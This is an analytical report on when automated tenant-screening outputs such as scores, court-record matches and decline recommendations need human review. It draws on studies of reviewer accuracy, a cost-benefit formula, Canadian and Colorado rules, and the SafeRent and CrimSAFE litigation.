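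The weaker result matters most for housing, where a risk score that is too high leads to a wrongful refusal. A hotline worker who dismisses a true warning may leave a child in danger, so a cautious worker will tend to follow warnings. Landlords have a similar reason to follow a high score, because they lose money when a tenant doesn't pay, while most of the harm from a mistaken refusal falls on the applicant. Reviewers in other settings sometimes lean towards leniency. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. With violent offenders, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

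### Wrong records and wrong predictions

In the Pennsylvania study, a score counted as wrong if the software would have given a different score with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the family, and the study doesn't show how often workers caught such errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, in tasks with a knowable answer, such as monitoring a cockpit or diagnosing a patient. With predictions about people's future behaviour, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people ignore software after seeing it make mistakes. Tenant screening can go wrong in both ways because it involves both kinds of task. A leasing agent can check whether an eviction record belongs to an applicant by comparing the date of birth with the court file, but has no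 way to check a prediction that the applicant will miss a payment next March.

Ignoring a good prediction can make a decision less accurate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become. Lay people generally preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human ones.

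These results are hard to apply to tenant scores because the harm from ignoring a score depends on how accurate it is. The CFPB found no independent or publicly available evidence that screening reports reliably predict how a tenant will behave. An experienced property manager who overrides a score might be discarding useful information or correcting an inaccurate prediction, and outsiders currently can't tell which.

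### Reviewers who correct errors unevenly

A reviewer can reduce the number of errors and still make the outcome less fair. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 100 Black applicants and 100 white applicants, and a leasing agent approves 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants anyway. The agent has prevented 80 wrongful refusals, but 70 Black applicants and 50 white applicants are still wrongly refused. The software alone would have wrongly refused equal numbers of each.

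The racial gap in jailing grew in Kentucky after bail judges began to receive risk scores, according to a 2019 study by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. But in Pennsylvania, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the software widened racial gaps.

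In one experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment added the teacher's ethnic background and produced the same result. However, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find this pattern. A national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had just broken, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

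A biased score should also be compared with the decisions of landlords who don't use one. Researchers test for discrimination by sending out pairs of people who differ in race but otherwise present themselves as similar renters. A 2005 study of this kind by Ross and Turner, cited by So, found that landlords offered Black renters less favourable terms, including on deposits. In Rosen and colleagues' work, small landlords screened informally, for example by looking at how clean an applicant's children and current home were. They often openly associated certain races and genders with less desirable tenants.

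These findings count against software too. Eviction and criminal records reflect earlier discrimination, so a score based on them can exclude Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates even if it never uses race. In the renters' half of its survey, TechEquity found that landlords accepted Black and Latino applicants far less often than white applicants, even after adjusting for income. But the survey doesn't separate landlords who used software from those who didn't, so it can't show whether the software made the gap larger or smaller.

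Housing providers therefore shouldn't assume that returning to unrestricted human discretion is a safe alternative to a flawed score. Reviewers pose less risk if they can only overturn refusals, because a biased reviewer then can't reject anyone the software accepted. Such a reviewer could still overturn refusals more readily for some applicants than for others.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

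Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review of algorithmic decisions can do more harm than not requiring it. Green says that people don't reliably correct algorithms, but officials believe they do, so they take concerns about error and bias less seriously once a reviewer is in place. Agencies then adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend. When a tool harms someone, the agency can avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer.

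Green writes about government, which in housing means voucher programmes, public housing and benefits. The argument also applies to private landlords wherever the law rewards them for having a reviewer, as California's rules do.

The Pennsylvania study, published a year earlier, is the best answer to the first step. Workers stopped 43 percent of the investigations that the software, acting alone, would have started because of mistaken mandatory warnings. They also caught many calls that the software had scored too low. Even a reviewer who catches a modest share of errors is better than none for the person whose case is wrong, provided the review introduces fewer errors than it removes.

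The later steps of Green's argument depend on what a provider gains by having a reviewer. In Colorado it gains almost nothing, and a legislature could also make providers prove that their reviewers correct errors. The argument is therefore strong against rules that treat a reviewer's presence as evidence of safety, but much weaker against rules that require review in addition to other duties. It also doesn't support letting software refuse people without review, since Green doubts that agencies should adopt these algorithms at all.

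But the hotline workers had advantages that many leasing offices lack, so their results probably show what review can achieve under good conditions.

### What raises and lowers the catch rate

Most of what researchers know about these conditions comes from outside housing. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Condition | Likely effect on the catch rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can consult records independently of the score | Raises it | Inferred from child welfare, where workers could open the county's own data (De-Arteaga and colleagues) |
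| The reviewer has experience of deciding without a score | Raises it | Inferred from the same study |
| The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the score | Probably raises it | Inferred by reasoning; neither the landlord experiment nor the hotline study tested it |
| The reviewer must answer to others for the decision | Raises it | Inferred from research in other fields |
| The reviewer has no authority to override | Reduces it to zero | Follows by definition; Mary Louis alleged this of Metropolitan |
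| The reviewer is short of time or the task is complex | Lowers it | Inferred from research in other fields |
| The landlord receives no underlying records | Reduces it to almost zero for errors in those records | Housing: about 40 percent of landlords in the survey by TechEquity |
| The reviewer doesn't distinguish an eviction filing from an eviction | Lowers it | Housing: the experiment by So |
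| The score comes first and the details are behind a link | Probably lowers it | Housing: landlords accepted fewer applicants, but the scores contained no errors (So) |

Of the conditions that may help reviewers catch machine errors, access to independent evidence has the best support. While the fault was feeding zeros into the software, the correct values remained in the county's data system, and workers learned things from the call that the software never had. But De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these conditions from their analysis and from talking to the county's staff. They couldn't vary them one at a time, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

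Access to the records isn't enough. The hotline workers and a third of the landlords in So's study could see the details, but only the workers used them well. This is probably because of their training. The workers had learned to interpret the raw data before the software arrived, whereas small landlords often lack the legal knowledge to read a court record. So recommends that screening reports include a guide to the difference between a filing and a completed eviction. Adding one would cost little, although some landlords may know the difference and refuse applicants anyway.

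The same reasoning supports having reviewers record a judgement before they see the score. A leasing agent who has already written "accept, income verified, eviction case dismissed" can compare that judgement with a score of 440 and must decide whether the score adds a reason to refuse. An agent who sees the 440 first may read the dismissed case as confirming it.

It is less clear whether reviewers should see an explanation of the score. The hotline software didn't provide one. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. They also ask whether workers hired after the software was introduced would catch as many errors, since they would never have done the job without a score. The same question applies to any leasing office where the staff have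 always worked with screening software.

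## A test for deciding which outputs must wait for a person

To decide which outputs must wait for a person, a housing provider has to ask what harm an output can do and whether anyone can undo it. It also needs to know how often the output is wrong, what a reviewer could learn that the software didn't take into account, and what problems a delay would cause. For example, a reviewer who catches half of all wrong outputs could be well worth paying to check evictions but not $20 fees.

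### What to ask about an output

Prior review protects people from adverse outcomes, so outputs that can't cause them don't need it. If software recommends accepting an applicant on the standard terms, making her wait for a reviewer can only hurt her. Rankings can cause adverse outcomes, because a landlord who moves one applicant to the top of the list moves the others down, and when only one flat is left, that amounts to refusing them.

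Whether an employee formally makes the decision matters much less. The landlords in So's experiment had full authority over their decisions, but a "mid" score still seems to have made some of them less willing to rent to applicants with minor records. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, takes the other view and asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output.

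Colorado's adopted rules, by contrast, presume that a score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). Staney writes for recruiters, but the Act uses the same concept of influence for housing. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. A landlord therefore has some chance of showing that the score made no difference, but only with good records.

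Whether a provider can reverse the harm often depends on how soon it acts. A landlord can almost completely undo a refusal an hour later, but not at all once someone else has signed the lease.

The test should use the error rate among outputs that hurt people. Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants, wrongly recommends refusing 20 of the 250 it recommends refusing, and makes no other errors. Its error rate is 2 percent across all applicants but 8 percent among the refusals, and the decision about whether to review refusals should be based on the 8 percent.

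A reviewer also needs evidence that the software didn't consider. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, software predicts that a tenant won't pay, partly because of lease violations on her record. The landlord had investigated some of them and found her not at fault, but the software had no data on those findings. Running it again would produce the same answer, so the Department concludes that a person must read the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop's software denies a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the cut-off. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly, and the Department requires nothing more. A reviewer adds about as little when software applies a fixed income limit to an income figure that nobody disputes.

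How much money a landlord loses by waiting for review depends heavily on the decision. A landlord loses about $61 for each day that a $1,850-a-month flat is empty. But if a landlord delays a non-renewal by a week to review it, the tenant keeps her home for that week and usually goes on paying rent.

### When review pays

One inequality combines these considerations. The table uses invented values for a hypothetical landlord whose software recommends refusing applicants, and who could have someone check each refusal before sending it.

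| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of outputs that are wrong | 8% |
| c | Catch rate | 50% |
| H | Harm of an uncorrected error | $3,000 |
| f | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns | 3% |
| L | Loss from each correct output wrongly overturned | $1,500 |
| K | Cost of a review, including delay | $30 |

Review pays when

p·c·H > (1 − p)·f·L + K

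The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, which is 0.08 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $120. The right side is the average cost of review. The reviewer wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 92 percent of refusals that were correct, at a loss of $1,500 each, which comes to $41.40 per case. The review itself costs $30, bringing the total to $71.40. Review therefore saves a net $48.60 per case. Across 1,000 proposed refusals, it would reverse 40 of the software's 80 wrong refusals, and the landlord would accept about 28 applicants it had good reason to turn down.

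With the other values unchanged, review costs more than it saves when the catch rate is below about 30 percent ($71.40 ÷ $240 = 0.2975) or when fewer than about 5 percent of the refusals are wrong.

A high catch rate isn't enough by itself. A reviewer who tossed a coin over each refusal would catch half the errors, but would also overturn half the correct refusals, at a cost of $690 per case. The Pennsylvania hotline workers' catch rate overstated how well they performed for much the same reason. A provider that measures its reviewers should therefore count both the errors they miss and the correct refusals they overturn.

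Delay can also reverse the result. If the review leaves the flat empty for one extra day, K rises from $30 to about $91 and the costs exceed the $120 benefit. The landlord in this example should either review refusals on the same day or avoid holding the flat empty during the review.

Most providers will have to guess at several of these values. A sample audit can supply p, and a provider can time a few reviews to estimate K. H is harder to estimate because people reasonably disagree about what a lost home is worth in dollars, but a rough figure is often enough. In the example, review is worth its cost whenever the harm exceeds $1,785, so the landlord only needs to decide whether a wrongful refusal harms an applicant by more than about one month's rent. If the harm is $10,000, as it might easily be for a family that loses its home, review is worth its cost even when the reviewer catches only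 9 percent of errors, but if the harm is $300, review isn't worth its cost even when the reviewer catches every error.

In the example, the landlord bears the $71.40 cost and applicants receive the $120 benefit. A landlord counting only its own money would review a refusal only to avoid losing good tenants or being sued. This is the best argument for requiring review by law where its total benefit exceeds its cost, rather than letting providers decide which reviews are worth the cost.

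Review on request prevents much less harm than prior review when the harm is hard to reverse. Using the same numbers, suppose that 20 of the 80 wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and the reviewer catches half of the errors, so ten people get a correction. If the flat is gone and the landlord can repair only a third of the harm, review on request prevents $10,000 of harm across the 1,000 refusals, compared with $120,000 for prior review. If everyone affected by an error asked for a review and the landlord could repair all the harm, review on request would do as much good as prior review at a small fraction of the cost.

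### What the formula leaves out

The formula can help a provider decide when to do more than the law requires, but it can't justify doing less, because some legal rights don't depend on cost. Fair housing law forbids a landlord from refusing someone because of her race, even if the refusal would save money. Where Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in a decision, a landlord can't use a 25 percent catch rate as a reason to skip that step.

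An average error rate can also hide harm to one group. An overall rate of 8 percent could mean that software is wrong about 5 percent of applicants in the majority and 20 percent of those in a minority that makes up a fifth of the total. With the other values unchanged, the benefit of review barely exceeds its cost for the majority but is more than four times its cost for the minority. A provider should set its policy for everyone using the error rate of the worst-affected group, and find out why the rates differ. Reviewing only the minority's refusals would be cheapest, but if the groups differ by race, the landlord would be treating applicants differently by race, which creates a separate legal problem.

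The formula is least useful when every case contains the same error. Suppose software counts dismissed eviction cases as evictions. If the landlord paid reviewers to catch this in each file, they would miss it in some. The vendor could instead correct the rule once. Case review can still help find such errors, since a reviewer who overturns six refusals in a week for the same reason has probably found a fault in the system.

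Colorado's August draft makes part of this distinction. In one example, a tenant with no violations and a perfect payment record learns that software has predicted she won't pay. All her data is correct, so the reviewer suspects the software, and the Department expects the landlord to audit it. If the software has malfunctioned, the landlord fixes it and decides again or, if it can't be fixed, has a person judge the evidence from scratch. The example doesn't cover the other tenants whom the same software scored. A landlord who finds such a fault should also recheck those tenants' cases, even if they haven't complained.

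The formula also compares reviewing an output only with using it unreviewed, and leaves out the option of not using it. If the landlord's reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, the review isn't worth its cost. But the software's unreviewed refusals would still cause an average of $240 of harm each. The landlord should then give the reviewers better evidence, fix the software or stop using it.

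### Canada's impact levels and Colorado's factors

Governments have already had to decide how much human involvement different decisions need. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels.

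| Level | Likely impact | How long it lasts | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software, without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software, without direct human involvement |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

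The Directive doesn't cover private landlords or provincial housing programmes, but its levels are easy to apply to their decisions. Turning down Mary Louis for the flat at Granada Highlands would probably belong at Level III, because she then spent years in a worse, more expensive home. An overcharge that a landlord finds and refunds within a month would belong at Level I or II.

Colorado's test for whether review is "commercially reasonable" gives much more weight to cost. According to National Law Review, the factors in the adopted rules include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. Mondaq describes a longer list in the October draft, which also included reversibility, the value of the available primary evidence, and the company's size and capacity. That draft named shelter as a basic human need whose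 loss counts towards the harm, and it made no single factor decisive. National Law Review presents its four factors as examples, so the adopted rules may well include the others, but a landlord who wants to rely on one of those would need to check the adopted text.

Most of the factors correspond to terms in the formula. Harm and reversibility determine H, the value of the evidence affects the catch rate, and the cost of the review is K. The October draft also let a company rebut the presumption in favour of review by showing that review could not change the outcome, which amounts to showing that the catch rate is zero. But the list has no factor for how often the software is wrong. A landlord whose refusals are wrong one time in five could therefore give the same reasons for declining a review as one whose refusals are wrong one time in a hundred.

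For housing, Canada's approach is the better starting point. It settles the question before anyone is harmed, and a department can't avoid human involvement at Level III by arguing that it costs too much. Colorado leaves the judgement to the company that would pay for the review, although the company must support a refusal with specific evidence. Colorado's size factor is especially awkward, because a tenant loses just as much whether her landlord owns three flats or 30,000.

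Canada's scheme also has two weaknesses. First, it requires a person to make the final decision at the higher levels even if that person is bad at catching errors, which invites Green's objection that a reviewer's presence makes a bad system look safe. Second, it assigns a level to a whole system, so unless a department separates approvals from refusals, applicants who would be approved may have to wait for a person as long as everyone else. Colorado's attention to the value of the evidence helps correct the first weakness, and its focus on adverse outcomes helps correct the second.

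### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

A provider could reduce the cost by reviewing only low-confidence outputs, an approach computer scientists call selective prediction. The software assigns a confidence level to each output, such as a 97 percent probability that an eviction record belongs to the applicant, and the provider sends everything below a chosen level to a person.

Reviewing only the refusals that the software marks as uncertain can work very well on average. Suppose the imaginary landlord's software produces 10,000 refusals, of which 800 are wrong, as before. It marks 2,000 as uncertain, and 500 of those are wrong. The other 300 errors are among the 8,000 confident refusals. If reviewers are equally good at both, each review of an uncertain refusal prevents $375 of harm and costs about $64, while each review of a confident one prevents $56 and costs $73. Reviewing only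 the uncertain refusals is therefore about $136,500 better than reviewing them all.

But nobody would look at the 300 confident errors, so nobody would discover a common cause if they had one. The software calculates its confidence from the data it has, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the data is right. If an eviction record belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth, the software could still report a nearly certain match. In Pennsylvania, a confidence rule would probably have missed many of the faulty scores, because the software could not distinguish a false zero from a real one.

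A particularly bad version of this rule is for a landlord to treat only screening scores near the cut-off as uncertain and review only those. With a cut-off of 450, an applicant who scores 445 gets a review and one who scores 310 doesn't, even though the 310 may result from someone else's large unpaid debt being recorded against the applicant. Large errors in the data move scores further than small ones, so reviewers would see many of the cases with small errors and miss those with large ones.

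A provider can reduce the problem by auditing a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. If outputs with a confidence score of 97 percent are right only 85 percent of the time in the audit, the provider should stop using the scores to choose cases for human review. The provider can also refer cases for reasons that don't depend on the scores, such as a missing middle name on a court record, a dismissed case, or a document from the applicant that contradicts the file.

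The most serious decisions should be reviewed even when the system's confidence is accurate. If an error causes $10,000 of harm instead of $3,000, reviewing the confident refusals prevents about $188 of harm per case, which again exceeds the cost of review. Confidence is more useful for deciding how closely to review such cases than whether to review them.

### Four classes of output

The answers to these questions place each output in one of four classes.

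| Class | Which outputs belong in it |
|---|---|
| Prior review | Those that could cause a severe or hard-to-reverse adverse outcome, where a reviewer has the evidence and authority to correct errors |
| Automatic action with review on request | Those that could cause an adverse outcome that the provider can fully undo, where the affected person will know about it in time to object |
| Automatic action with sample audit | Those that cause no adverse outcome, or whose errors are too small for most people to contest |
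| Not used at all | Those that are unlawful, contain a known error that nobody has fixed, or could cause severe harm through errors that no reviewer could catch |

One product will usually produce outputs in several classes. If a landlord accepts applicants on the standard terms whenever they score 500 or more, those acceptances can take effect immediately, with a sample audit. A recommendation from the same software to refuse someone who scored 440 needs human review first.

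Fewer decisions qualify for review on request under this test than under the law. A large landlord in California could refuse people automatically and review only the refusals that applicants appeal. Under this test, a person should review each refusal before it takes effect, because the flat will usually be gone before an appeal ends. California requires the business to explain how the software used a person's information and how the output affected the decision, according to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. Review on request depends on such explanations, since few people will contest a decision they don't understand.

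Sample audits suit small errors that affect many people. If an audit finds that software has mistakenly added $5 a month to 2,000 rents, the landlord should refund all the affected tenants, even though very few would have asked for a review of a $5 increase.

Providers should decide whether to use an output at all before they design a review for it. Otherwise they may hire reviewers to make an unsuitable output acceptable. A landlord who receives a score without the records behind it gains almost nothing by adding a reviewer. The landlord needs to obtain the records or choose tenants without the score.

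## Tenant screening: scores, record matches and recommendations to decline

A tenant screening report combines several AI outputs, and a reviewer can check some of them much more easily than others. The screening company may match the applicant to court records, confirm her income, look for signs of forgery in her documents, calculate a score and recommend whether to accept her. A leasing agent can often find out in minutes that an eviction record belongs to someone else, but can't tell whether a score gives too much weight to an old medical debt, because the company keeps the weights secret.

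### Court records that are wrong or out of date

According to tenant screening guidance from the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2024), the screening company enters details the applicant supplied, and software searches for the same person in public databases and in datasets bought from courts or data brokers. A false match occurs when the software attaches another person's record to the applicant, which is most likely when the applicant has a common name and the court record contains little else to compare.

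Even a low rate of false matches can produce many wrongful refusals. Suppose 10,000 people apply to landlords who refuse anyone with an eviction record, and 300 of them have one. The software finds 285 of those records, but it also attaches somebody else's record to 1 percent of the other 9,700 applicants, or 97 people. About a quarter of the 382 people it matches therefore have no eviction record. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants had a record, false matches would outnumber true ones.

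A reviewer can catch most of these errors by comparing the date of birth, middle name and past addresses in the court file with those on the application. If the court file lacks these details, the reviewer can ask the applicant.

Records can also be out of date. HUD explains that some companies buy a dataset once and never update it to reflect later changes to the court's records. If a judge dismissed an eviction case in June, a report in September may still show it as open. A reviewer can't see this error from the report alone, so she has to check the court's current records. If the court has sealed the case, she won't find it there and has good reason to ask the company where its record came from.

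Even an accurate, current record may reveal very little about an applicant. According to HUD, screening reports tend to include eviction cases regardless of outcome, and criminal records as minor as traffic tickets. A reviewer therefore has to know the difference between an eviction filing and an eviction, a distinction many landlords in So's experiment ignored.

In November 2025, HUD rescinded its notice on keeping arrest records out of decisions about public and subsidised housing, according to CARH, a trade group for affordable rural housing. An arrest is still not evidence of guilt, so a reviewer should find out what happened after it.

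### Income checks and suspected forgeries

Income checks usually go wrong because the data is incomplete. A payroll database may omit a second job or self-employment, and software that reads a bank account may misclassify a regular wage as a one-off transfer. A reviewer can usually confirm the applicant's income with recent payslips or a phone call.

A screening rule can also use the right income but the wrong rent. Suppose a landlord requires income of three times the rent, and an applicant for a flat at $1,850 a month earns $2,400, well below the required $5,550. If she has a voucher that covers 69 percent of the rent, as Mary Louis's did, her own share is about $574, so she would need an income of only about $1,720. A reviewer who knows about the voucher can see the mistake immediately, while software that applies the rule to the full rent will repeat it for every voucher holder.

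Software that looks for forged documents may flag an honest applicant because she combined her payslips into one file or her small employer uses an unusual format. The flag is a reason to investigate, but a landlord may treat it as proof that the applicant lied and stop listening to her. A reviewer should phone the employer on a number found independently, since a forger could have supplied the one on the payslip.

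### The score that ignored a voucher

The composite score is harder to check because it can be wrong even when every record behind it is right. Louis and Monica Douglas, together with a community organisation in Somerville, Massachusetts, made this argument when they sued SafeRent and Metropolitan in May 2022. The suit was a private class action, although some accounts call it a Justice Department case. In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view of the law in a case between other parties.

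According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the plaintiffs alleged that the formula gave no credit for the share of a voucher holder's rent that housing authorities pay, which averages more than 73 percent. They also argued that the formula's use of credit history lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants in particular, citing an Urban Institute study that put median credit scores at 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

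Metropolitan knew that Louis had a voucher, so a leasing agent could have corrected for its absence from the score. To correct the weight given to her debts, the agent would have needed to know what that weight was. Cohen Milstein doesn't give Louis's score or the property's cut-off, but the same objection would apply however far below the cut-off she scored, because the formula ignored the source of most of her rent.

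SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, did not apply to it because landlords decide whom to accept. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the claims under that Act against either company. She held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score and that it had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. A practice has a disparate impact when it formally treats everyone alike but disproportionately harms a protected group. Kelley dismissed the claims under a Massachusetts consumer protection law. Because a judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the ruling meant that a scoring company could be liable, but it did not decide whether SafeRent was.

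The parties then settled for $2.275 million. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 20 November 2024) covers voucher holders who were denied housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent score. The court can enforce the agreement, including its five-year limits on scores and recommendations for voucher holders, until five years after SafeRent confirms that it has changed its practices. The order states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the score discriminated.

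The settlement dealt with the flaw by removing the score. That was probably better than asking leasing agents to correct each score, since they would have had to guess how many points a voucher was worth.

### CrimSAFE and the hidden record

A recommendation to decline can hide an error that would be obvious from the records. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He had suffered a traumatic brain injury in an accident the year before. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a tool from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (now SafeRent Solutions). The report read "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him.

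The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) explains how CrimSAFE works. The landlord chooses which offences count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. Every user can open the records by default, but the landlord can restrict access, and WinnResidential had hidden them from its on-site staff. An earlier ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, describes CrimSAFE as notifying the manager of "disqualifying records".

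CrimSAFE's report included a request for the landlord to verify that the records applied to the applicant. The leasing agent couldn't do so without access to the records, and told Arroyo only that WinnResidential had denied the application. She learned in December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The following April, the court there told her that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a state human rights hearing and about 14 months after refusing him. In its answer to the state complaint, the company said it did not know the facts behind criminal findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, although its managers could have opened them.

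The record did belong to Mikhail, so checking only his identity would have revealed no problem. A reviewer would have had to open the record to see that it showed a charge with no conviction, and could then have asked whether that was a good enough reason to stop a severely disabled man from living with his mother.

### Who answers for a "disqualifying" label

The trial court ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not subject to the Fair Housing Act. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but upheld the result. It held that the Act doesn't exempt any type of company, so a screening company can be liable if its conduct directly causes a refusal. But it found that WinnResidential's decisions caused this refusal, because WinnResidential had chosen which records counted, hidden them from its staff and turned Mikhail down. The court said CoreLogic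 wasn't liable merely because it could have foreseen such refusals.

Arroyo also relied on the cat's paw theory, under which someone who manipulates the formal decision-maker can be responsible for the decision. The court rejected this because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information under criteria that WinnResidential had chosen. It also dismissed the claim of the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had sued alongside Arroyo, because spending money to oppose a product doesn't by itself entitle an organisation to sue. Future challenges will therefore depend more on individual applicants, who may never learn what was in the report.

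After this ruling, a landlord who lets staff see only a label should expect to be held responsible for the refusals that follow, since the landlord chose that setting and can hardly blame the vendor for it. But WinnResidential settled with Arroyo, so no court decided whether it broke the law.

A company that sells a secret score may be in a weaker legal position than one that filters records. The Second Circuit stressed that CoreLogic did not create the screening policies, whereas SafeRent wrote the formula that ignored vouchers. SafeRent could reply that the landlord still chose the cut-off and sent the refusal. The Second Circuit covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont, so its ruling doesn't bind the Massachusetts court that heard Louis's case, and other courts may rule differently.

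### Why a dispute often comes too late

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports, requires landlords to give refused applicants a notice. In it, the landlord must identify the screening company, say that the company didn't make the decision, and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. HUD rules also require owners of subsidised buildings to send a written denial, and HUD's *Program Requirements and Best Practices Regarding Denial of Admission in Multifamily Assistance* advises them to combine the notice and the denial in one letter.

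The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects job applicants earlier than it protects renters. An employer who intends to reject someone because of a background report must first give that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. A landlord can refuse an applicant first and notify them afterwards.

Once an applicant disputes an error, the screening company generally has 30 days to investigate, and up to 15 more if she sends further information during that time. If a landlord refuses her on 3 May and she receives the report and disputes it on 10 May, the company can take until 9 June to answer. The Act doesn't require the landlord to keep the flat empty until then, which would cost about $2,250 at a rent of $1,850 a month. If she wins the dispute, she gets a corrected report that will help her with the next landlord, but the one who refused her doesn't have to reconsider under the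 Act.

Arroyo had more trouble getting her son Mikhail's report. WinnResidential sent the required notice, but the Arroyos never received it. In September 2016, CoreLogic told her that she needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who lacked the mental capacity to grant one. In November it agreed to accept the court certificate that made her his conservator, or legal guardian, if the copy showed the official seal, but the copies she sent did not show it. The trial court awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages for the period when CoreLogic had asked for a document she could not obtain. The appeals court reversed the award because she had never sent valid identification, even after learning what was needed.

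Landlords could avoid much of the delay by voluntarily following the employer's sequence. If a landlord sends the applicant the record before refusing her and gives her a day or two to respond, she can point out that the date of birth is wrong while the flat is still available, without first winning a formal dispute. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* instead includes a request to give applicants less time to dispute inaccurate information, to speed up screening. The concern about speed is reasonable, but a short wait before the refusal does much less harm than a month's wait after it.

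### Whether HUD's screening guidance is still in force

HUD does not appear to have withdrawn its 2024 screening guidance. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents that it withdrew effective September 2025. They include guidance on housing advertisements that HUD issued on the same day as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance itself. HUD announced 13 more withdrawals in July 2026. Williams (2026) reproduces that list for a housing advocacy group in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, and the screening guidance is not on it either.

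Landlords and tenants still shouldn't rely heavily on the screening guidance. HUD says it is continuing its review and has decided to withdraw any guidance that fails one of three criteria, including whether the guidance reduces compliance burdens. The two lists also include HUD's 2016 and 2022 guidance on criminal records, and the screening guidance cites the 2022 document to support its position that screening companies can be liable.

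HUD's screening guidance applies however much a human is involved, and it doesn't treat having a human decide as a defence. HUD wrote that a landlord remains responsible after handing most of the work to a screening company, and that the company can be responsible too, even if the landlord formally decides, because its score or recommendation may influence the outcome. The Second Circuit's ruling now limits the guidance on the company's responsibility in the states that court covers. The guidance isn't binding, so it could never have forced a landlord to have a person check a refusal.

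### Where the disparate-impact rules stand

Under HUD's disparate-impact regulation, the plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect. Human review before a refusal could matter at this last step. If a landlord's automatic refusals fall mostly on Hispanic applicants because of false matches, a plaintiff could argue that having a person check each match first would protect the landlord equally well and wrongly exclude fewer people.

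HUD proposed removing this regulation in the Federal Register (2026) on 14 January. Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* traces the proposal to President Trump's executive order telling agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. HUD does not seem to have issued a final rule. The Second Circuit applied the three-step test in Arroyo's case five weeks after the proposal, and in September the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard.

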